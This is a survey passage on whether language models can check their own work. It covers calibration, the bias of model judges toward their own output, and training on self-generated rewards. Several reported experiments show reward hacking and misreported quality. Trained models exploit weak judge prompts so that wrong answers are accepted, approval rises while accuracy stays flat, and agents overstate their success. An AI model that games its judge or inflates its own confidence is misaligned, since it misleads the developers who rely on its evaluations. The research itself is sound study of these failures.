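The curve fitted their experiments well, but they measured quality by the model's uncertainty about its answers, not by whether the answers were correct. They also selected answers partly for their low uncertainty, so the selection itself created some of the gap. The result is therefore better evidence that a model's confidence levels off than that its accuracy does.

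*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) measured how much a text changes when a model repeatedly reviews it without further training. In 144 sequences, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash went through ten rounds of self-critique on arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective writing. The main measure of "informational change" was edit distance, the share of the text that changed from one version to the next. In the half of the sequences with no outside check, edit distance fell by 55 per cent, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. In the other half, the model received one outside check in the third round, such as the result of a calculation, and edit distance rose from 0.148 before the check to 0.190 after it.

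Edit distance measures how much a text changed, not whether it improved. It would fall in the same way whether a model corrected its mistake in the second round and then left the answer alone or kept repeating an error. The rise after the check could come from the model copying the new result into the text. DeVilling writes that accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed the same or fell slightly in the unaided sequences, which would rule out early correction as the explanation, but gives no accuracy figures. The three models were small and cheap even in 2025, so the study provides little evidence about current ones.

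### Training a model to check

If ordinary training does not teach a model to check its work, a developer can train it to do so directly. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of training on the same mathematics problems. One rewarded a model for solving them. The other showed the model its own solutions and rewarded it only for correctly judging whether each was right. Its judgments were checked against reference answers. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so the model could not succeed by approving everything.

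The researchers then asked the models to judge another model's solutions.

| Size of Qwen2.5 model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to check them. This holds for the two smaller models, but the largest one improved by 4.4 points when trained to solve and by 5.0 when trained to check. The difference might disappear in larger models, which they did not test.

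They also found, more surprisingly, that training the models to check answers taught them to solve problems. On six mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4 per cent when trained only to check and 38.9 per cent when trained only to solve. The version trained to check used about a quarter as many tokens. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave 40.3 per cent. Using the smallest model's verdicts to choose among its answers helped less. On one competition test of 30 problems, accuracy rose from 3.3 to 6.7 per cent, which is one more correct answer.

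Proofs are harder to grade than numerical answers, because a proof can reach a true conclusion through faulty steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs and check them. Before this training, the model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separate checking model easily found flaws in them.

The company first had mathematicians score a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). It trained the checking model to predict these scores and explain them. A checker could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for an invented reason, so DeepSeek trained another model to judge whether the faults it listed were real. The proof-writing model then had to add a critique and a score to each of its proofs. Its reward, for output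 in the right format, was

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its critique)

The model earns nothing for a worthless proof if it gives the proof full marks, but it earns 0.24 if it gives the proof a zero and correctly explains why. A perfect proof earns 1 if the model scores it correctly and 0.76 if the model wrongly scores it zero. The model therefore does best by solving the problem, but it also gains by reporting a failure accurately.

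For the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and rewrote the most promising ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the proof the model had rated highest. They judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Each problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks. On the others, it usually found real faults in its own work.

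People graded these contest proofs, so the results are much stronger evidence than a curve in the paper that shows proofs improving over as many as eight successive attempts. DeepSeek's own checking model graded the proofs for that curve, so the grades would not reveal a weakness shared by the writer and the checker. The contest results also do not show how much self-checking helped beyond writing so many proofs, because the researchers did not report how a random choice among the same proofs would have scored.

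### Whether stated confidence matches success

A model that cannot correct a mistake may still be able to indicate, through its stated confidence, that it has probably made one. That confidence should be calibrated, meaning that the model succeeds on about 70 per cent of the tasks it gives a 70 per cent chance of success. Confidence should also be higher for successes than for failures. A model that succeeds on 35 per cent of tasks and reports 35 per cent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates do not help anyone decide which tasks to check.

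*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested both properties on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps) attempted each task. Another agent built on the same model then read the finished code and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
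|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

SWE-bench Pro's faulty tests can explain only part of this gap. OpenAI considers roughly 30 per cent of the tasks broken. Even if the tests for all of these had rejected working solutions, GPT-5.2-Codex would have succeeded on at most 65 per cent of tasks and Gemini on 52, both well below their estimates. Opus would have succeeded on at most 57 per cent, close to its estimate of 61.

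The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimate for a randomly chosen successful attempt was higher than its estimate for a randomly chosen failed one 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Estimates made before any code existed did slightly better for all three models, but the differences were too small to be statistically clear. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from the task's difficulty.

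Watching the work in progress did not help much either. Opus's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three quarters. But it fell slightly more in the attempts that succeeded than in those that failed, so stopping work when confidence dropped would have ended many good attempts. An earlier paper, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. All the models tested were overconfident, though most could predict their successes better than chance. Some, but not all, became more cautious after failures.

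The attempts that Kaddour and colleagues studied lasted at most about 15 minutes, so their figures may not apply to work that takes an agent hours. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's average calibration error, the typical distance between stated confidence and actual success, from 42 to 30 points. But its estimates fell by almost the same amount for successes and failures, so the reviewer had become more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. Rescaling the original estimates to fit the results reduced the error to one point. For Gemini and Opus, the estimates fell more on failed attempts, which would be a real improvement if it holds up in a larger sample.

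Training can improve confidence more directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model state its chance of eventual success at every step of simulated household tasks. After each attempt, the model received a reward for each estimate, c, with Y equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

If the true chance of success is 30 per cent, a model that estimates 30 per cent scores 0.79 on average, while one that estimates 90 per cent scores 0.43. No other estimate has a higher average score than the true chance. In the live household tasks, this training cut the calibration error from 42 points to below 12 without reducing the success rate.

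Hathidara then separated two abilities that are easy to confuse in an average. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A user could therefore rely on it more to decide which tasks to pass to a person than to choose the best of several attempts. The study ran each version of the live training only once, with a small model in a simulated setting.

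A separate model can also estimate whether an agent succeeded. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a simple model that makes this prediction from features of the agent's entire run, and reports better calibration than existing methods on eight benchmarks.

### When self-checking works

Self-checking is most dependable when the task sets a condition that the model can test piece by piece. In one task used by Kaddour and colleagues, a library website had to include an identifier in its search results. Two reviewers using the same model assessed a one-line change that turned out to fail. The first found the change plausible and gave it an 85 per cent chance of being correct, without testing whether the identifier would reach the results. The second, which had been told to look for faults, followed the data through the program, found that a later function would leave the identifier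 out, and gave the change a 25 per cent chance.

Tools help in a similar way when their results could contradict the model's answer. Running code can expose a mistake that the model would miss when rereading the code. DeVilling points out that a test that always passes provides no correction, and neither does a search that returns the model's own claim in different words. A model that writes its own tests can easily run into this problem, since it may leave the same case out of both the tests and the code.

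Where no such test exists, specific training has produced the clearest gains, with a training signal from outside the model. Chen and colleagues used reference answers, Hathidara used task outcomes, and DeepSeek used mathematicians' scores. In its last two rounds of training, DeepSeek replaced the mathematicians with automatic labels. The system labeled a proof correct only if repeated checks found no genuine fault, and it discarded uncertain cases or sent them to experts. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment, but the checking model had already learned from people what a valid proof looks like.

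## Tests of whether models favour their own output

A model that accepts too many of its own wrong answers may be just as lenient with other models' answers, or it may favour its own. The difference matters when an improvement loop compares its system with others, because a judge that favours its own answers can rank the wrong system first. Researchers test for this by having models judge their own answers alongside those of other systems.

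### How a model judge works

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to grade answers to open-ended questions that had no reference answer. In one version, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In another, it scores a single answer. Pairwise choices can detect small differences, but comparing 20 models takes 190 pairings per question. Scoring each model's answer separately takes only 20 verdicts, but it can miss these differences, and the scores may shift if the developer changes the judge. A developer can also supply a rubric so that the judge rates qualities such as accuracy and clarity separately.

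According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers now use model judges to compare models, provide rewards in reinforcement learning and filter synthetic training data. A judge's mistakes can therefore affect both what a model learns and how well it appears to perform.

In early tests, GPT-4 agreed with people on 80 to 85 per cent of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with one another (81 to 82 per cent), as Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. But judges tend to prefer longer answers, even when the extra text adds nothing, and their choice can depend on which answer comes first. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that swapping the order of two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5's 58 per cent and Llama 2's 89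 per cent. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and either average the results or treat a reversal as a tie. This does not correct self-preference, because a judge that favours its own answer may choose it in both positions.

### Separating preference from quality

Suppose a model compares 100 of its answers with a rival's and picks its own 74 times. It may be biased, or its answers may be better. If its answer was really better in 60 of the comparisons, it chose itself 14 times too often. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split this excess into two parts:

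bias = (share it should lose × how often it picks itself there) − (share it should win × how often it picks the rival there)

If the model picked its own output in 20 of the 40 comparisons it should have lost, and the rival's in 6 of the 60 it should have won, the bias is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14. Because the two terms can cancel, a judge that made ten mistakes of each kind would have a bias of zero but still be wrong in a fifth of all comparisons.

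This calculation requires knowing which answer was better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, where they could check the answers. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven others. Models that were better at a task were usually better at judging it too. In mathematics comparisons with only one right answer, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 97 per cent of the times it chose its own.

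When the model's own answer was the wrong one, however, it still chose that answer 86 per cent of the time in mathematics and 73 per cent on the multiple-choice questions. Both results can hold because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. But a self-improvement loop depends most on its judge in those cases, since they contain the mistakes it could correct. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this bias.

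Open-ended answers need a different reference, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority verdict of three outside models. It subtracted the share of wins that this panel gave a model from the share the model gave itself. Against a Llama model of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself 52.3 per cent of wins and the panel gave it 54.5, so it slightly underrated itself. A comparison with only the Llama model's verdict, which gave Qwen 50.0 per cent, would have suggested self-preference. Small models judged themselves much less accurately. The Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters overrated itself by 41.7 points, and the one with 14 billion by 2.1.

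Only the large biases are well supported, because the panel used as the reference was imperfect. It agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons, and it gave one model 66 per cent of the wins where people gave it 63. A three-point error in the reference could produce or hide a two-point bias.

*Beyond the Surface* found that larger models are less biased, and Chen and colleagues found that stronger models defended their mistakes more often. These findings can both be true because *Beyond the Surface* measured net bias over all comparisons, where undeserved wins and undeserved losses cancel out. Chen and colleagues' figures for wrong answers cover only comparisons in which the judge's own answer should have lost.

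A judge that often picks its own wrong answer may be unable to tell which answer is right on a question it could not solve, rather than favouring itself. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and left the rival answer unchanged. The table gives the average probability that the judge chose the worse answer, with the middle column calculated from the other two.

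| Judge and task | Its own worse answer | Another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple choice | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 per cent of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported exceeded this control. The share varied widely, and Qwen2.5-72B kept more than a third of its measured preference in mathematics, although that result rests on only 20 wrong answers. The control addresses the cause of the errors, not the harm they do. A loop that used Qwen2.5-72B as its judge would be affected by the whole 54 per cent, including the part unrelated to authorship.

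Yang and colleagues applied another control to 20 models, many of them more recent. Two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each answer out of ten, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores differed by at most a quarter of a point. They counted a choice only if the judge made it with the answers in either order. They then subtracted the rate at which the judge chose a given answer when neither of the two was its own, to remove any general preference for a style or length.

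LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74 per cent of these evenly matched pairs, against a baseline of 43 per cent, which gives it a self-preference of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19 per cent, against a baseline of 42 per cent, for a self-preference of −23 points. Eight models overrated their own answers, nine underrated theirs and three were close to neutral. Llama-3.2-3B, one of those three, was neutral only because it rarely chose the same answer when the order was swapped.

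*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly wide range on Arena Hard, a set of difficult chatbot questions. GPT-4o scored itself 38 per cent below the other judges' average, and GLM-4-flash scored itself 90 per cent above it. Underrating can also do harm, because a loop that used such a judge to compare its system with outside rivals could discard real improvements.

These newer figures also depend on model judges as the reference. Yang and colleagues automatically sorted pairs of answers into equal and unequal quality, and three human experts' own groupings agreed with that sorting 79.8 per cent of the time on cases chosen to be difficult. If GPT-5 and Gemini both miss something that Claude detects, Claude's correct verdicts will look biased. Still, several of the strongest models in the test had large biases, so there is no sign that choosing a more capable judge removes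 the problem. Asking a biased judge to choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then taking the majority, reduced its bias by about a third on average.

### Recognition, style and labels

Models may favour their own output because they recognise it. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 picked out its own news summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using summaries of 500 articles, raised their accuracy above 90 per cent. The models preferred their own summaries more strongly as they became better at recognising them.

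Fine-tuning might have changed the preference in some other way, so the researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks such as counting vowels. These models fell on the same line relating recognition to preference. The researchers point out that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. A rerun of the test also raises some doubt about how much harmful preference there was to explain. Roytburg and colleagues used the same two collections of news articles and had GPT-5 decide which summaries were inferior. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones.

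A judge could also favour its own text without recognising it, because a model's own wording is still highly probable to it when it judges the text. If judges rate text higher for this reason, changing the wording should weaken the preference. *Beyond the Surface* tested this by having another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in the same lively style. The excess share of wins that Llama-3.1-8B gave its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and the 70-billion-parameter version's fell from 3.3 to 1.4.

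Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the models' own wording by having them choose from ready-made sentences. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one. Each model's selections were distinctive enough that a simple program identified which model had made a selection 51 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

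Average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. Before these adjustments, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher, but most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly.

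They then matched each judge's own selections with equally rated ones by other models, and showed the judge every selection twice, labelled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as their own, whoever had made it. Six judges both raised scores for work labelled as theirs and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for work labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them for work labelled as another model's.

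The effect was smaller and less uniform when the models judged full research proposals. On a ten-point scale, the label raised the overall score by 0.20 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. The labels were explicit, and many judges in real use are given none. A loop that asks a model to review "your previous answer" does supply such a label, but its developer can easily leave it out.

Chae and colleagues take the blind result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a model's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. That goes too far, because the models wrote none of the text in those selections, whereas the rewriting experiment changed the wording itself. Together, the results suggest that a judge can respond both to familiar prose and to being told whose work it is reading.

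### Judges from other model families

If a model favours its own work, evaluators can use another developer's model as the judge. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for judging and using it in none of the systems under test, but warns that the bias may persist because different families learn from overlapping text. Preference leakage is a judge's bias towards models related to it, for example through shared training data.

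In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour their own image captions. Twelve models that can read images wrote 54,000 captions and scored all of them. After adjusting for caption quality and each judge's strictness, the researchers found that each model rated its own captions relatively highly. Some related models also favoured one another. LLaVA-1.5, for instance, favoured captions by other LLaVA models. The researchers think reused components and overlapping training data are responsible, but they did not test this by varying either.

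Shared training can also make bias harder to detect. *Beyond the Surface* reports that when two different models were trained on the same data, each showed less preference for its own answers over the other's. This makes comparisons between the two fairer. But if they now write alike, both may prefer that style to a third model's, and a test that compares only the pair would not detect this.

An outside judge can share a model's mistakes as well as its tastes. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show how badly this can distort scores. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a developer uses its answers as the answer key. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A gets 5 more right and B gets 15 more. Each model disagrees with the key only on the extra questions it gets right, so A scores 95 and B scores 85. B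 is more accurate but scores lower because it shares fewer of the judge's mistakes.

Real models do not overlap so neatly, but the distortion also appears in practice. Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3-70B to mark the ten leading models of mid-2024 on a large multiple-choice test. Llama-3-70B was itself right on 79 per cent of the test, yet its marking changed the models' ranking considerably. Even a judge that is right about 90 per cent of a model's answers can score that model up to 10 points too high or too low, so in the worst case it could reverse the order of two models almost 20 points apart.

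Using several judges helps reduce errors that differ between them. Zhang and colleagues trained a program to pull each judge's scores towards the average of ten judges, and the scores' correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The researchers acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as favouring long answers, the average will still contain it.

Evidence from self-improving systems is more limited. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) studies agents whose every component, including the judge, comes from one model family. It reports that it could not determine which of the judge's faults are specific to that family and which are common to model judges in general. Human experts scored only 15 of the 54 programs in its test of code quality, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the rest.

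### A false improvement and how to correct it

Even a judge that favours no author can report progress that did not happen. Suppose versions 1 and 2 of a system each answer 60 per cent of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers from both. Version 2 has learned to make its wrong answers more convincing, so the judge accepts 40 per cent of them, compared with 30 per cent of version 1's.

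| Out of 100 answers | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 54 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Judge's score | 66% | 70% |
| True score | 60% | 60% |

The judge reports a gain of four points, all of it from wrong answers that it marks as correct. A routine check of the judge might not reveal the problem, because it correctly assesses 82 per cent of version 1's answers and 78 per cent of version 2's, close to the level of agreement that made model judges popular.

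To correct the scores, the developer has people label a random sample of answers from each version and compares their labels with the judge's verdicts on the same answers. On average, in a sample of 500 answers from version 1, people would mark 300 as right and the judge would mark 330. The judge's score of 66 is therefore 6 points too high, and the corrected score is 60. For version 2, people would mark 300 as right and the judge 350, so its score of 70 is 10 points too high and is also corrected to 60. Dorner and colleagues use a refined form of this method, called prediction-powered inference, which gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

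Another approach is to estimate how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers and work backwards. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these two rates into its statistical model and can let them vary between kinds of output. In the simplest version of the idea,

true score = (judge's score − acceptance of wrong answers) / (acceptance of right answers − acceptance of wrong answers)

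For version 2 this gives (0.70 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40), or 60 per cent. But if the developer reused the judge's rates from version 1, the result would be (0.70 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 67 per cent. The correction would then increase the false gain from four points to nearly seven. A loop changes the kind of mistakes its system makes, so the developer has to label new answers while the loop runs.

### How many human labels a judge can save

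The developer also needs many of those labels. With 500 from each version, the corrected difference would typically be off by almost three points, so the developer could not rule out a real gain of four points. Without a judge, it would take about 4,800 labels per version to reduce the typical error to one point.

A judge reduces this number according to how closely its verdicts track the truth. If it supplies an unlimited number of verdicts and the developer weights them as well as possible, then

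labels needed with the judge = labels needed without it × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. In the example, ρ is 0.62 for version 1 and 0.53 for version 2, and the requirement falls from 4,800 to about 3,200 per version. The judge saves a third of the human work, although it is right about four times in five.

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so no unbiased method of combining its verdicts with human labels can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. A developer who would need 1,000 labels without the judge needs at least 500 with it, however many verdicts the judge provides. In the paper's experiments, the reduction was usually less than half, and exceeded half only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

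In a self-improvement loop, by contrast, the current model often judges a successor that is supposed to be better. The limit does not apply where checking is easier than answering, because the judge may then be more accurate than the model it judges, for example when it can run a program that the model wrote. The strictest form of the limit covers only yes-or-no scores, but Dorner and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for graded scores.

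## Training experiments in which the model's own verdict is the reward

A model that judges its own answers can also supply the reward for its own training, so the developer needs few or no labels. Errors in these verdicts do more damage than errors in a ranking of finished models, because training on them changes the model that produces the next answers and, in many designs, the next verdicts. Researchers usually keep the correct answers out of the reward and use them only for auditing.

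### Where the reward comes from

In the most direct design, a model writes several answers to a question and grades each of them. The developer pairs accepted answers with rejected ones, trains the model to make the accepted ones more likely, and repeats the process with the updated model. Meta's *Self-Rewarding Language Models* took this approach. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* added a meta-judge, which grades the model's verdicts so that the model can learn to judge as well as write. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) note in *RecurSE* that such methods usually keep some outside anchor, such as ready-made preference pairs or a frozen reference model. People also write the grading instructions.

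Test-time reinforcement learning scores a model's answers by a vote among them instead of checking them against an answer key. The model answers each question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Each answer that matches it earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The developer supplies only the questions and a program that recognises when two answers are the same. Another method, INTUITOR, doesn't need a vote because it rewards the model for being confident in what it writes.

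A model can also set its own problems. In Absolute Zero, the model proposes reasoning tasks based on code and then solves them. A code executor runs programs to check that each task is valid and each solution is right. The model therefore needs no questions or answers from people, but the reward still comes from outside it. R-Zero also generates its own problems, but it treats the model's most common answer to each one as correct, so nothing outside the model checks the labels.

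*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for two of these methods, Absolute Zero and INTUITOR, with those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model that its makers had trained to follow instructions. On the mathematics test MATH-500, Absolute Zero scored 74.4 per cent and INTUITOR 75, against 73.5 for the instruction-trained version. On word problems with tables, Absolute Zero scored 68.8 per cent, against 91.9. Both methods started from the raw model, so these figures don't show how much either method improved it.

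### Puzzles whose solutions are easy to check

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, also known as *Reinforcement Learning from Self Reward*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) measured the gain directly. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is (7 × 3) − 2. A solution takes some search to find but only one line of arithmetic to check. A frozen copy of the model judged the answers and was shown only the final answer, so persuasive commentary could not affect its verdicts.

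The trained model scored about 20 per cent above the baseline, about the same as a model trained with an exact checker. But Simonds and colleagues had tried four sets of instructions for the judge, and the model learned to exploit three of them. In those cases the judge began to accept wrong answers, and the reward rose while the true score did not. The model did not exploit the most explicit set, which the researchers had refined specifically to reduce false acceptances. They could count false acceptances because they had the exact checker, so the true answers helped them choose the judge even though those answers were never part of the reward.

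In a second experiment, the model also wrote its own practice problems in integration, a branch of calculus where an answer can be checked by differentiating it. Its score on the qualifying exam for a student competition at MIT rose by 8 points to 43 per cent, one point above GPT-4o. The gain amounts to fewer than two of the exam's 20 problems. Progress then levelled off, and Simonds and colleagues suspect that the frozen judge limited it. When GPT-4o judged a different Qwen model, that model's score rose from 50 to 67 per cent. GPT-4o itself scored only 42, so when checking is easier than solving, a judge can evidently help train a model that solves problems better than it does.

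### Rising approval and flat accuracy

School mathematics problems have definite answers too, but a judge that isn't given the answer may have to solve the problem again to check a proposed solution. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran the self-play experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite as a case of errors shared between judges. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them. Zhou deliberately kept its accuracy low by making it answer without reasoning at length. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted and ran a second round.

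On 1,319 test questions, the judge's approval rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy went from 20.9 to 20.2 per cent. In samples of wrong answers, the original judge accepted 65 per cent before a round of training and 89 per cent after it. The later errors were shorter and tidier, so padding does not explain the increase. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and kept everything else the same, approval stayed level and accuracy rose by about three points.

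The size of the gap depends on how often the model is wrong:

approval − accuracy = (share wrong × acceptance of wrong answers) − (share right × rejection of right answers)

The gap can therefore never exceed the share of wrong answers. At 20 per cent accuracy, false approval can produce a gap of up to 80 points. A version of the model that could reason at length was right 84 per cent of the time and had a gap of about 9 points after training. Zhou's headline figure overstates the danger for a model that is usually right, but developers mostly want to improve models on tasks where they still fail often.

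Adding judges did not solve the problem. After training, a panel of one Qwen, one Llama and one Gemma model unanimously accepted 65 per cent of the wrong answers, up from 44 per cent. When Zhou used the panel's verdicts as the reward, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41 to 73 per cent, and acceptance by a larger Qwen model not used in the training rose from 56 to 85 per cent. However, when a Gemma model both wrote and judged the answers, approval rose without a gain in accuracy in only three of five runs, and the other two showed no inflation.

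The judge accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers when it was only told to recompute, but 1.2 per cent when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer. In a stricter version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer. When this version was used as the reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but accuracy still did not improve.

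The test conditions favoured this remedy, because the judge solved 93 per cent of the problems when it worked them out, far more than the model it was judging, which could not reason at length. On harder programming problems, committing to its own answer first helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion slightly worse, because the smaller judge's solutions were mostly wrong. Essays and research plans also have no single answer for the judge to commit to.

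### Rewards for confident mistakes

A majority vote can be wrong and still give mostly correct rewards. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times. Four attempts give 12, which is wrong, one gives the correct answer, 15, and the other eleven give different wrong answers. The vote wrongly rewards the four 12s and wrongly denies a reward to the 15, but it correctly denies one to the other eleven. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, describes a case in which, at the start of training, only 37 per cent of the majority answers were correct but 92 per cent of the rewards were.

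Now suppose the model has grown more confident, so that twelve attempts give 12, one gives the correct answer, 15, and three give other wrong answers. Thirteen of the 16 rewards are then wrong. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, call this a self-confirming loop, since each reward for a popular mistake makes the mistake more popular. A softer rule that rewards each answer with its share of the votes would give the 12s 0.75 instead of 1. Here it would reduce the average error in the rewards from 0.81 to 0.63, but the popular mistake would still get the highest reward.

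To separate the causes, Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic with rewards corrupted in controlled ways. For the same total error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Their remedy combines the votes of several models trained in parallel and emphasizes answers on which the models disagree. It improved on the best single-model method by 6.2 per cent and came within 3.6 per cent of training on true answers.

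Training on self-made rewards can fail over longer runs. *Checking the Checkers* reports one majority-vote run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another, the model's accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent. One study that the review covers tested a range of self-made rewards, including confidence, and all of them eventually collapsed, by roughly 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. In a different study, the model exploited a frozen confidence scorer after about 100 steps, while a scorer that changed with the model lasted 150 steps.

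Better scores on the training questions can also hide damage. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, used verdicts from two separate Gemini models to train three Qwen models that can read images. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, one pairing of model and judge gained 9.6 points on the training questions and 8.0 on new ones. On MMMU, a broader test of academic subjects, six pairings gained an average of 3.5 points on the training questions but lost an average of 1.4 on new ones.

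The held-out set had only 200 questions, so the loss amounts to about three of them, though four of the six pairings did worse than before. The judges were only part of the cause. Even training on correct preferences gained 6.7 points on the training questions but just 0.8 on new ones, so little of what the models learned carried over. Keeping only pairs in which the judge was highly confident about the preferred answer turned the average loss into a gain of 1.0 point. A developer who had validated the judge on MathVista and then watched only the training questions on MMMU would have missed the loss on new questions.

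### Does self-reward teach anything new?

Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024 that self-improvement works by sharpening, which means concentrating probability on answers the model could already give. Suppose a model answers a question with 12 in 60 per cent of attempts, 15 in 30 per cent and 20 in the rest. Training on the majority answer then raises the share of 12 to 90 per cent. If 12 is right, single attempts become more reliable, but a majority vote before training would already have given the right answer. If 15 is right, the model now gives the right answer less often.

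If training on a question changed only the model's answers to that question, single answers after training could at best match the accuracy of the majority vote before it. Test-time reinforcement learning has beaten that limit. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a result in which the method raised the accuracy of one Qwen model's majority answers on MATH-500 from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent, and single answers after training were on average more accurate than the original majority vote. In the paper's own experiment, the majority answer to new questions changed from wrong to right about three times as often as it would have from fresh sampling alone.

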